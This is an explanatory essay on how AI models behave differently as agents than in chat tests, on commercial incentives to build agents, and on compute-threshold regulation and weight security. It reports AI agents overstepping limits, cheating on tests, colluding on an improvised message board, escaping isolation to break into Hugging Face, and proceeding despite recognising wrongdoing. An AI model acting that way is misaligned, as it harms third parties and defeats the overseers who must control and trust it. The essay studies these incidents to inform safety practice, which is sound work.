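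An Anthropic study from November 2025 suggests one way such a gap can arise. It dealt with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. A model that learned to do this in the kind of reinforcement learning Anthropic uses for its products went on to misbehave more broadly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report that standard training on human preferences then made the misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the training had worked.

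This is probably because this kind of safety training is much like a questionnaire. It typically compares two replies to one short prompt and moves the model towards the better one. Suppose the company with the email program has accidentally trained its agent to send false warnings, and then trains it in conversation to say that lying to customers is wrong. The agent may learn to say so but keep sending the warnings, because the conversational training never included a customer's account, a deadline and a `send` command.

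Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young support training and testing the model as an agent, but doubt that this is enough, because customers can put the model into scaffolds that its developer has never seen. How much this matters depends on how far a model's conduct varies between scaffolds. In the coding experiments with mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code, ability often carried over well, but conduct wasn't measured.

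Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the question remains open. They say it is unclear how large the gap between a model and its agents usually is, or how it changes with more training. They also exclude methods that examine a model's internal workings, and they expect that most of their objections don't apply to those methods.

### The same test with different models

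Different models behave differently in the same test, so scaffolds and situations don't determine everything. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to TNW's report, a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested Astra without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the programs that normally block dangerous hacking.

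These figures count completed attacks, so they may reflect both how inclined each model is to attack and how capable it is of succeeding. The results would look the same if both models had attempted an attack in 35% of runs, but Astra had succeeded five times in six and Sol less than one time in five. The difference hardly matters to a potential victim, but a developer who wants to fix the problem needs to know whether Astra is more inclined to attack or only better at it.

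OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software-security company Socket, gives figures from another simulation. In that simulation, monitors recorded 34 serious violations by Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, although Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

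Both rankings could be right, because a model may break fewer rules in ordinary work and still be more dangerous when breaking one would solve its problem. Astra's rate of serious violations was about 0.06% in the simulation that Socket describes and 29.2% in UK AISI's. The two tests count different things, but the gap between these rates is far larger than the roughly fivefold gap between the models in UK AISI's test. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to warn that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

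Models differed less in UK AISI's tests for cheating, where the rules prohibited certain shortcuts to the solution of a hacking exercise. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

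The worst model cheated less than twice as often as the best. Sol, the newest of the three OpenAI models, cheated slightly more often than its predecessor.

A third comparison came from an accident in July 2026. UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. These are counts rather than rates, so they may overstate the difference in propensity between the models. Mythos 5 could have made most of the runs, or a few of its runs could have produced most of the actions.

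The conditions of that test also contributed. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the cyber classifiers. It had named the systems that the agents could attack but hadn't told them explicitly how they could use the internet. The institute considers this omission a possible cause of the incident.

In a test by Irregular, a security company, one of OpenAI's models broke into a real website, almost entirely because of how the test was set up. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and the fictional target in one exercise had the same name as the real site. The model apparently believed that the site was part of the exercise, a mistake that a model with good intentions could have made.

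None of these comparisons isolates the predictor, because Sol, Astra and Mythos 5 have all had extensive further training.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent is given a known weakness in a program and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

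The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI says in its incident report that they were looking for solutions online, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out what the hidden strings were, but they wrongly predicted that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject an answer found by cheating. In fact, they could have submitted their answers and received full marks. A more accurate prediction would have kept them away from Hugging Face, but they would still have cheated.

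About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI withheld how many agents it had launched with each model, so these shares don't show which model was more likely to join the attack. But OpenAI attributes the main intrusion to the research model, which is comparable in scale to Sol but was trained differently, to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

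### What training had taught the agents

OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from earlier training runs and found that cheating had increased as training went on. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software it wasn't allowed to see. It obtained the original, copied it and earned a reward. During one run, agents also tried to probe the surrounding computer systems more often. The frequency of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

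OpenAI believes that the messaging grew out of legitimate training in teamwork. Some of it also came from flaws in the training environment. Agents had been exchanging messages through an internal service since May, and the research model was in training while this was possible. The model thus learned a behaviour because of a fault in one environment and carried it into the next. These findings come from OpenAI, and METR did not investigate the origins of the behaviour.

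The agents had the relevant moral knowledge. Most of them would presumably have answered correctly if a questionnaire had asked whether an AI may break into another company to pass a test. METR found that they often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a stranger because it considered the plan manipulative. But such scruples rarely limited what the agents did, and METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

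### Missing safeguards and impossible tasks

OpenAI had turned off several protections that its customers' agents have. It disabled the cyber classifiers because the test was meant to measure the models' full hacking ability. The agents also ran without the commercial agents' instructions to stay within bounds, and without the second model that reviews risky actions. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym, and found that its commercial scaffold and instructions could reduce the rate more than 100-fold.

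If this holds up, it is the clearest evidence so far that the same model can be much safer in one agent than in another. But OpenAI calls similar experiments preliminary, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its research systems. A 100-fold reduction may also be too little when there are very many agents, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. If one in 100 of 20,000 agents would attack an outside system, there would be 200 attackers. A 100-fold reduction would leave two on average, with an 86% chance of at least one if the agents acted independently. One or two agents would probably have done less damage than 700, because, according to METR, the group achieved results that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have.

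The tasks pushed the agents towards cheating. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and the benchmark's creators think many of its tasks are impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also let some agents work for far longer than its products allow, and agents that did more reasoning were more likely to join the board.

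Most agents never joined. Tens of thousands were launched, so the 1,200 that did were at most about 6% of the total. But METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began quickly took part. The models were evidently disposed to join in, but this disposition usually appeared only after an agent had faced an impossible task and found others in the same position.

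### Which single change would have prevented it

Keeping the test off after 5 July would almost certainly have prevented the breach, and would have required no new technology. OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken administrative control of an internal service. They closed the routes they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July. By the early hours of 8 July agents had reached the internet again.

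That sequence also shows the weakness of relying on better isolation. A perfect barrier would have protected Hugging Face, but OpenAI had just repaired its barrier, and the agents found another gap within a day. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The alert would have helped only if the team had then stopped the test, which the staff who received the June alarm did not do.

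Removing the 198 unsolved tasks would have been easy and would probably have prevented this particular attack, since nearly all the discussion was about them. Making every task solvable would be harder. The misconduct in May began in ordinary training runs, when agents needed files they couldn't reach, and OpenAI says it can't guarantee a fair way to succeed in training on this scale.

Leaving all the commercial safeguards on would probably have worked too, but the classifiers would have defeated the purpose of testing hacking ability. OpenAI could perhaps have kept the instructions to stay within bounds and the reviewing model, neither of which forbids an agent to exploit the program it is supposed to attack. It hasn't published a test of whether these would lower the measured ability.

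The attack would also not have started if the agents had stopped when they recognised that it was outside their task. Unlike repairs to ExploitGym, a disposition to stop would have helped in UK AISI's July test, where the internet was on by design and there was no barrier to strengthen. But OpenAI can't yet reliably train this disposition into a model, and its tests and UK AISI's gave conflicting results on whether Astra is any better than Sol at stopping.

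## Why companies turn prediction products into agents

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which models that only answer questions could not have done. OpenAI and its main competitors build agents anyway. Gwern's essay on tools and agents gives two reasons to expect this. Agents are worth more to users because they act without waiting for a person, and they become better predictors because they choose their own data, computation and tools. If both are right, a company that sells only predictions will have a less useful product and, eventually, less accurate predictions.

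### The cost of waiting for a person

Making one step of a process faster can't save more time than that step takes. Gwern applies this rule, known as Amdahl's law, to the people who approve a system's actions. Suppose the email program takes 10 seconds to choose a draft and an employee takes 50 seconds to approve it. An infinitely fast model would cut the total from 60 seconds to 50, while removing the employee's approval would cut it to 10.

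The employee also catches mistakes. If each check costs 50 cents, a bad email costs the company $100 and one draft in 100 is bad, checking saves an average of $1 per email, which is more than it costs. With a better model that writes one bad draft in 1,000, checking saves only 10 cents, so the company has a reason to stop. Improving the predictor therefore strengthens the case for letting the planner act alone. The calculation leaves out any harm to customers that the company doesn't pay for, so the company may stop checking too early.

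Gwern's example of this change is "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of their own errors, including clicks on the wrong square. Chess has exact rules and a clear result, so a program can stop needing human supervision sooner in chess than in most jobs. Gwern accepts that laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

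### Choosing what to learn

Suppose an engineer wants to know at what temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees a part fails. Finding the answer to within about a degree would take on the order of 1,000 tests at random temperatures. It takes ten if the engineer tests at 500 degrees first, then at 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range. In simple problems like this, the number of tests needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon$ with random tests, but only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ with well-chosen ones.

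Gwern also argues that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose to just answer. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

Language models are mixed evidence for this part of the argument. They learn most of what they know from a fixed collection of text, without running experiments. Tools seem to have helped OpenAI's deep research agent. But tools also helped GPT-4 on the GAIA questions when a person chose which ones it used, so a predictor can benefit from tools without choosing them itself.

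Gwern's examples of useful "actions" include some that take place entirely inside a model, such as attention, which lets a network concentrate on the relevant parts of its input. A model that only prints probabilities can use attention too, so these examples don't show that good predictors need to act on the world. Looking things up does require a way to act on the world, though a much narrower one than sending email or spending money. Even this can be dangerous, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in search of information.

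### From the next line to the whole change

Code completion began as a pure prediction product. GitHub, a Microsoft company, developed Copilot with OpenAI and introduced it in June 2021. Silicon Republic's *GitHub’s code-writing AI is now available for all developers* (2022) compares it to predictive text. Copilot suggested code as a programmer typed, and the programmer decided whether to keep it. More than 1.2 million developers used the free preview. GitHub released Copilot to individuals on 21 June 2022 for $10 a month or $100 a year (GitHub, 2022). In December it added a business version at $19 per user a month.

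Cursor, a code editor made by Anysphere, also did well with completion. Sacra's investor research report *Cursor bets on developer augmentation* puts Cursor's annualised revenue at about $100 million at the end of 2024, from roughly 360,000 developers who mostly paid $20 to $40 a month. By March 2025 this had doubled to $200 million. At that time, according to Truell's *The third era of AI software development* (2026), about 2.5 times as many people used Tab, Cursor's completion feature, as used its agents. Anysphere therefore moved towards agents while its prediction product was thriving.

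By February 2026, the ratio had reversed, and Cursor had twice as many agent users as Tab users. Agent use had grown more than fifteenfold in a year. Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, attributes the change to better models that could use more tools and carry out longer series of actions. This fits the calculation about checking emails, in which a better predictor made it worthwhile to stop supervising each step.

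Each of Cursor's newer agents runs on its own virtual computer. A programmer describes a task and leaves, and the agent writes and tests code for hours before returning a finished change with logs and a video. Truell reports that these agents created 35% of the changes that Anysphere accepted into its own code. In April 2026 the company released Cursor 3, which InfoQ (2026) describes as an interface for managing several agents at once instead of editing files.

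Anysphere has an interest in making agents look popular, and its own programmers are probably unusually keen to use them. The figures also don't show that agents have replaced people. Programmers still set the task and review the result, but they now approve whole changes instead of individual lines. They changed for the reason Gwern gives, which is that waiting for approval of every line would waste most of a fast agent's time. But the agent can now run many commands before anyone looks at its work.

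Copilot also moved from completion towards agents. By April 2026, GitHub (2026) was describing it as an "agentic platform" and saying that agentic use was becoming the default. TechSpot's *Satya Nadella argues that Microsoft's AI bet is paying off* reports 4.7 million paying Copilot subscribers, up 75% in a year, though this total doesn't separate completion from agents.

### How charging by use rewards longer runs

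A monthly fee suits code completion because each suggestion costs the seller very little, but agents made the same fee expensive to maintain. GitHub said that customers could pay the same for a quick question as for a session of several hours, and that it had been absorbing much of the extra cost. In April 2026, as use surged, Microsoft temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to several individual plans, according to Neowin's *It's official* (2026).

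On 1 June, GitHub began charging all Copilot customers by use. The basic individual plan still costs $10 a month, but it now includes $10 of credits, which the customer spends on tokens at each model's listed price. Customers who use up their credits can buy more. Code completions don't use credits.

The new prices make long runs profitable for the seller instead of costly. Suppose a run costs the seller $5 in computation. Under a flat fee, the seller loses $5 each time a subscriber starts one. If the seller instead charges 20% more than its costs, it earns $1 from that run and $10 from a run ten times as expensive. GitHub says that charging by use reduces the need to restrict heavy users.

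Long runs are especially lucrative for the seller because a simple loop resends the whole context at every step, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the tokens sent. The bill grows more slowly than this because sellers usually charge less for text the model has recently processed. The seller earns money even when the agent repeats steps without making progress.

Heavy users matter most under this system. Cursor (2026) reports that the top 10% of its users use nearly two-thirds of all tokens, about 17 times as many per person as everyone else. Most of these heavy users start new work while another agent is still running.

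Customers may get better results for the extra money. Cursor found that about a third of single-turn conversations led to a proposed change, compared with more than four-fifths of those with at least 12 turns. Programmers accepted 67% of the changes from the short conversations and 59% of those from the long ones. Overall, about 22% of the short conversations and 47% of the long ones produced an accepted change. But a turn is presumably a message from the programmer, so the difference may come from the programmer's guidance rather than from the agent working alone. Programmers may also give up early on tasks that are going badly, which would make short conversations look less productive.

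Competition limits how much a seller can gain from waste. On Cursor's own benchmark, the average cost per task ranges from $0.31 with Claude Haiku 5.5 to $10.51 with Claude Fable 5.2, and customers can choose the cheaper model or set a budget. Microsoft nevertheless plans to extend usage-based pricing. Directions on Microsoft (2026) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that every product the company sells per user will become "a per-user and usage business".

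### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

A whole economy might also gain from agents. For RAND, a research organisation, Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, modelled two extreme futures from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work. In "Agent World", it can replace them completely. The two economies produce

$$Y_{\text{tool}}=K^{\alpha}(AL_H)^{1-\alpha}\qquad Y_{\text{agent}}=K^{\alpha}\left[A(L_H+\omega L_{AI})\right]^{1-\alpha}$$

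where $K$ is physical capital, $A$ is the level of technology, $L_H$ is the number of human workers and $L_{AI}$ is the number of agents. Each agent does the work of $\omega$ people, from one to ten, and $\alpha$ is 0.35. If there were as many agents as people and each did one person's work, output would be $2^{0.65}$, or about 1.6, times as high with the same capital and technology.

AI also speeds up research in both worlds. Tools make each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, while agents do research themselves. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy has bought, and after a certain year their number can grow faster as hardware gets cheaper. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

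| Scenario | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy is 3.55 times the size of Tool World's by 2045. A few runs with explosive growth greatly raise this average. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be about 1.7 times as large. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the runs, when agents were inefficient and hardware was scarce.

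The best predictors of the gap are the number of agents a unit of hardware can run, for which Sytsma tried values up to a thousand times apart, and the share of GDP spent on computing hardware, which ranged from 0.3% to 10%. The gap also grows with the share of researchers that are agents, from small when that share is under a quarter to enormous when it exceeds 90%.

The model's assumptions largely determine which world comes out ahead. The human population limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World, so Agent World's lead is unsurprising, as Sytsma acknowledges. The model also assumes that agents are safe, that they can replace any worker and that the transition causes no disruption. Sytsma notes that studies of current AI tend to find that it complements human workers, which fits Tool World better. The results are therefore an upper estimate of the incentive to build agents.

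Even with these generous assumptions, the model implies a limit to the risk worth taking for agents. Sytsma calculates that staying in Tool World until 2045 would be justified if it brought safety or other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 years of current GDP, depending on how risk-averse society is. A company deciding whether to sell agents has little reason to make this calculation, because it collects the revenue while other people bear much of the risk.

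### What companies have adopted

In May and June 2026, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about their organisations' use of AI. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, meaning they had gone beyond pilot projects. That was up from 27% a year earlier, while the figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

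Of the respondents, 37% said that AI had contributed to their organisation's earnings, about the same share as in 2025. This suggests that large companies are adopting agents without waiting for clear evidence of profit. It doesn't show that agents are unprofitable, because the question covered all uses of AI and benefits may take longer than a year to appear in the accounts. About one respondent in five said that running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

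Chatbots remain more common than agents. Of all respondents, 47% said their organisations were scaling chatbots, and about 20% said they were scaling agents. The gap may close, since chatbots have been on sale for longer, but many organisations evidently still find uses for a system that mainly answers questions.

Developers also have reasons to make agents less autonomous. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers of agents at IBM. One developer's agent had tried to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything on a computer. The developers often reduced such risks by limiting what made their products agents:

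| What developers limited | Number who described doing so | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 15 | Replacing the agent's free choice of steps with a fixed workflow |
| Environment | 8 | Providing only tools with a narrow, specific purpose |
| Autonomy | 7 | Asking a person to confirm before deleting anything |
| Goals | 5 | Giving the agent easier problems |

Twelve developers said that safeguards reduced performance. As one put it, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is." The interviews come from a single company, whose business customers may be more cautious than most. They suggest that commercial pressure can encourage safeguards as well as discourage them, since an agent that deletes a customer's files is bad for business. However, the developers gave risks to their product priority over wider harms, such as lost jobs, so an agent that reliably sent profitable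 lies might have worried them less.

### Drexler's bounded services

The engineer Eric Drexler disagrees with Gwern about where the market will lead. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* argues that narrow systems will win economically despite the benefits of agency. In his view, people mostly want particular tasks done, such as translating a contract or designing a circuit, and AI services, each with a limited job, budget and time, can do them. Together, these services could do nearly everything a general agent could, without any one system pursuing a broad goal for years.

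The IBM developers' fixed workflows support Drexler, as do the many customer-service agents that are only allowed to look up answers in approved documents. Cursor's history supports him only in part. Its agents take on much larger jobs than completion did, but each job still ends with a change for someone to review. It is harder to say who connects the services. A manager who buys fifty of them has to divide up the work, pass results along and deal with failures. By Gwern's reasoning, the manager will want an agent to do this work too, and that agent's goal could be as broad as the manager's.

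Drexler's services also don't have to be pure predictors. A service that repairs one bug and stops is still an agent while it runs. His argument therefore supports limiting agents' goals and available actions more than it supports selling only predictions.

### Products that still only predict

Weather forecasting has remained mostly predictive because a forecaster can't change tomorrow's rain and no single action would suit everyone who uses the forecast. A farmer may delay a harvest, while an airline may reroute a plane. Some users may attach planners of their own, such as a program that buys electricity when the forecast shows a cold night, but the forecast itself stays the same.

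Programs such as AlphaFold, which predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, have remained predictors for a different reason. A biologist who wants to use the result usually has to make and test something in a laboratory, which can take weeks. By Amdahl's law, removing the few minutes the biologist spends reading the prediction would save almost no time overall. An automated laboratory would change this, because a planner could then choose each experiment from the results of the last, as the engineer chose the next temperature.

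Code has none of these protections, because a computer can run a program in seconds, test whether it works and usually undo the change. Even so, code completion has survived as an inexpensive feature of products that now earn money from agents.

### Whether prediction-only deployment can last

A single company can keep selling only predictions in fields where acting on them is slow, dangerous or impossible for software. In programming, it would probably lose customers to competitors whose agents complete the task. It also couldn't easily keep its model from becoming an agent, because customers with programmatic access can write a loop that acts on the model's predictions. Even LawZero is researching how to extend its predictor to agents.

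An agreement among all the leading companies would remove their fear of losing customers to one another, but each company could gain by breaking it. Customers could still write their own loops, and companies outside the agreement could use open-weight models. A voluntary agreement might delay the shift to agents, but it is unlikely to last if agents are as profitable as the companies expect.

A law against agents could make selling them less profitable. If selling agents would earn a company an extra $1 billion, a $5 billion fine with a 10% chance of detection would cost it $500 million on average, too little to deter it. But a company can hardly sell agents to millions of customers in secret, so detection would be much more likely and the same fine should work. Private use of open-weight models would be far harder to detect. Governments would also face pressure to relax the law if they believed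 growth estimates like Sytsma's and saw other countries allowing agents.

A legal ban on agents could therefore stop companies from selling them openly, at least for a while, but many private agents would keep running. A law that allowed agents to do limited jobs and required approval for dangerous actions would face less pressure, because customers could still buy much of what they want. The IBM developers already impose similar limits on their own products, though mainly where leaving them out would hurt business.

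## Rules and safeguards aimed at the predictor

Lawmakers worried about advanced AI have mostly regulated the model rather than the loop that turns it into an agent, because few companies can train a leading model while thousands of people can write the loop. Their rules apply to models whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations, known as a compute threshold.

### Four laws and their thresholds

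A developer can estimate the number before training begins. Next-word training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with $N$ parameters that learns from $D$ tokens needs about

$$C\approx 6ND$$

operations. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to $3.8\times10^{25}$ operations, which is above the European Union's threshold and below those of California and New York.

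| Law | Threshold | Whom it binds | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Duties in force since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | Developers, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
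| New York's RAISE Act | $10^{26}$ | Much the same large developers | Similar disclosures, with incident reports within 72 hours | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | $10^{25}$, adjusted yearly | Developers of advanced AI in the United States | Stop training and modifying covered models until a new federal department has set rules | In committee in both houses of Congress |

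In the EU, a model above the threshold is only presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a large scale. Its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that does. Models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

California and New York mainly require disclosure, and neither requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, but only up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest such developer.

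The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would impose a pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. During the pause, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Afterwards, companies would need authorisation to develop such models and approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Some reckless violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

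The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines partly as AI that can plan and carry out actions that would destroy or disempower humanity. A model that only outputs probabilities can't carry out actions, but it might be able to if a scaffold gave it enough ways to act. Whether the ban applies could therefore depend on the planner, although the threshold is based only on training.

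As The Standard describes it, the pause would prevent a developer from retraining a released model, even to repair a safety fault. It might not prevent a customer from putting that model in a better scaffold, because doing so changes none of the model's parameters. The bill is unlikely to become law soon. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it, and the Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models.

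### Dangerous models below the threshold

Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was the more capable model. OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning, which was adding more ability for the same compute than further next-word training. A compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. California's law counts the operations used for reinforcement learning, but that doesn't solve this problem if each one adds more ability than an operation used for prediction. Epoch AI expected the pattern to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute again.

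Training by someone other than the original developer more easily falls outside the rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about $1.3\times10^{25}$ operations. The techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed typically need far less, so a company could turn Llama into a much better agent and stay well below the limit.

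None of the thresholds counts computation at the time of use. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If Llama makes 1,000 attempts at a problem and writes 10,000 tokens each time, it uses about $8\times10^{18}$ operations, or one five-millionth of the computation used to train it. Computation at the time of use can greatly improve performance. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum, with no further training, more than tripled its ARC-AGI-3 score in the Standard harness.

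A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation. If a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations writes worked solutions and a model trained with $5\times10^{24}$ learns from them, the small model acquires some of the large one's ability but stays below every threshold in the table. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs.

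Companies have a commercial reason to do this with their own models, because small models are cheaper to run. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, lists Anthropic's prices as $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also reports a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and used it to improve Sonnet instead of releasing it.

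Any fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needs $10^{26}$ operations today will need about $1.1\times10^{25}$ in two years. It will then fall below California's threshold and only just exceed the EU's. Regulators could lower the threshold, but that would also cover more harmless models.

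### Guarding the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights (its learned parameters) can run the predictor without the owner's monitoring and train it further. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send them out in about 11 minutes. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to one gigabyte an hour, the theft takes about 34 days, which gives security staff far longer to notice.

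Anthropic has cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to Fortune (2026). This should also make it harder for an agent to reach the internet, which OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic has begun to require tightly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

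These measures bind only the company that adopts them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that all developers of leading models secure their whole development environment against both insiders and outside attackers. Even perfect security wouldn't prevent distillation, because a customer can collect a model's outputs without access to its weights. Anthropic therefore also wants channels for developers to report distillation attacks to the government.

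Open release deliberately gives up this protection, and nobody can reverse it. If Meta withdrew Llama 3.1, every downloaded copy would keep working. A regulator could fine Meta but couldn't recall the copies, and anyone with a copy can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Publishing weights also has real benefits, since outside researchers can examine the model and a hospital can run it without sending patients' records to another company. But the developer has to decide once, before release, whether the model will be safe in every scaffold that anyone later builds. Since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, guarding one company's weights mostly delays the spread of an ability rather than preventing it.

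### OpenAI and Cursor

A developer that keeps its weights private can also stop serving a customer. In August 2026, SpaceX, which had already absorbed Musk's xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would end its contract to supply Cursor with models. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed an end date of 12 November, which gave Cursor the longest notice the contract permitted, and refused to supply any new models before then.

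OpenAI's stated reason was that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken them before. It also mentioned its responsibility for how customers would use Astra. It did not claim that Cursor's agents were dangerous.

The cut-off would have removed one predictor from Cursor's agents without stopping them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* puts OpenAI's share of Cursor's model traffic at about 5%. Users could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts for chat and agent requests, but not for code completion or cloud agents. Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

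OpenAI had planned to give the agent maker Cursor no new models, but it didn't go through with this. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the product Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the entire GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most capable model.

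The agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs, but neither company has published the details. OpenAI may have used the threat of cutting off access to get safer terms. It may also have wanted the revenue before listing its shares, a possibility TechCrunch raised, according to Clubic. Either way, a company cuts off access when doing so serves its own interests, which may not match the public's. Cutting off access also works only if other suppliers can't or won't replace the model.

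### Testing for scaffolds that don't exist yet

Developers decide whether a model needs more protection largely by testing it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published policies on how they will test for severe risks and what safeguards they will apply.

To be useful, such a test has to measure the most capable agent that anyone could build from the model before the next test. A poor scaffold can hide most of a model's ability, as Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy required testers to assume that attackers might steal the weights or get around the model's refusals. They had to test versions without safety training and allow for the scaffolds, extra training and expert prompts that a realistic attacker could obtain.

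Better scaffolds will also appear after the test, so the developer needs a margin. Suppose the developer considers a model dangerous if an agent built on it completes 50% of a set of simulated cyberattacks, and the agent completes 30% with the best current scaffold. If new scaffolds have recently added up to 15 points every six months, the score should be no higher than 45% at a test six months from now. If the next test is a year away, the score could reach 60% by then, which is over the limit.

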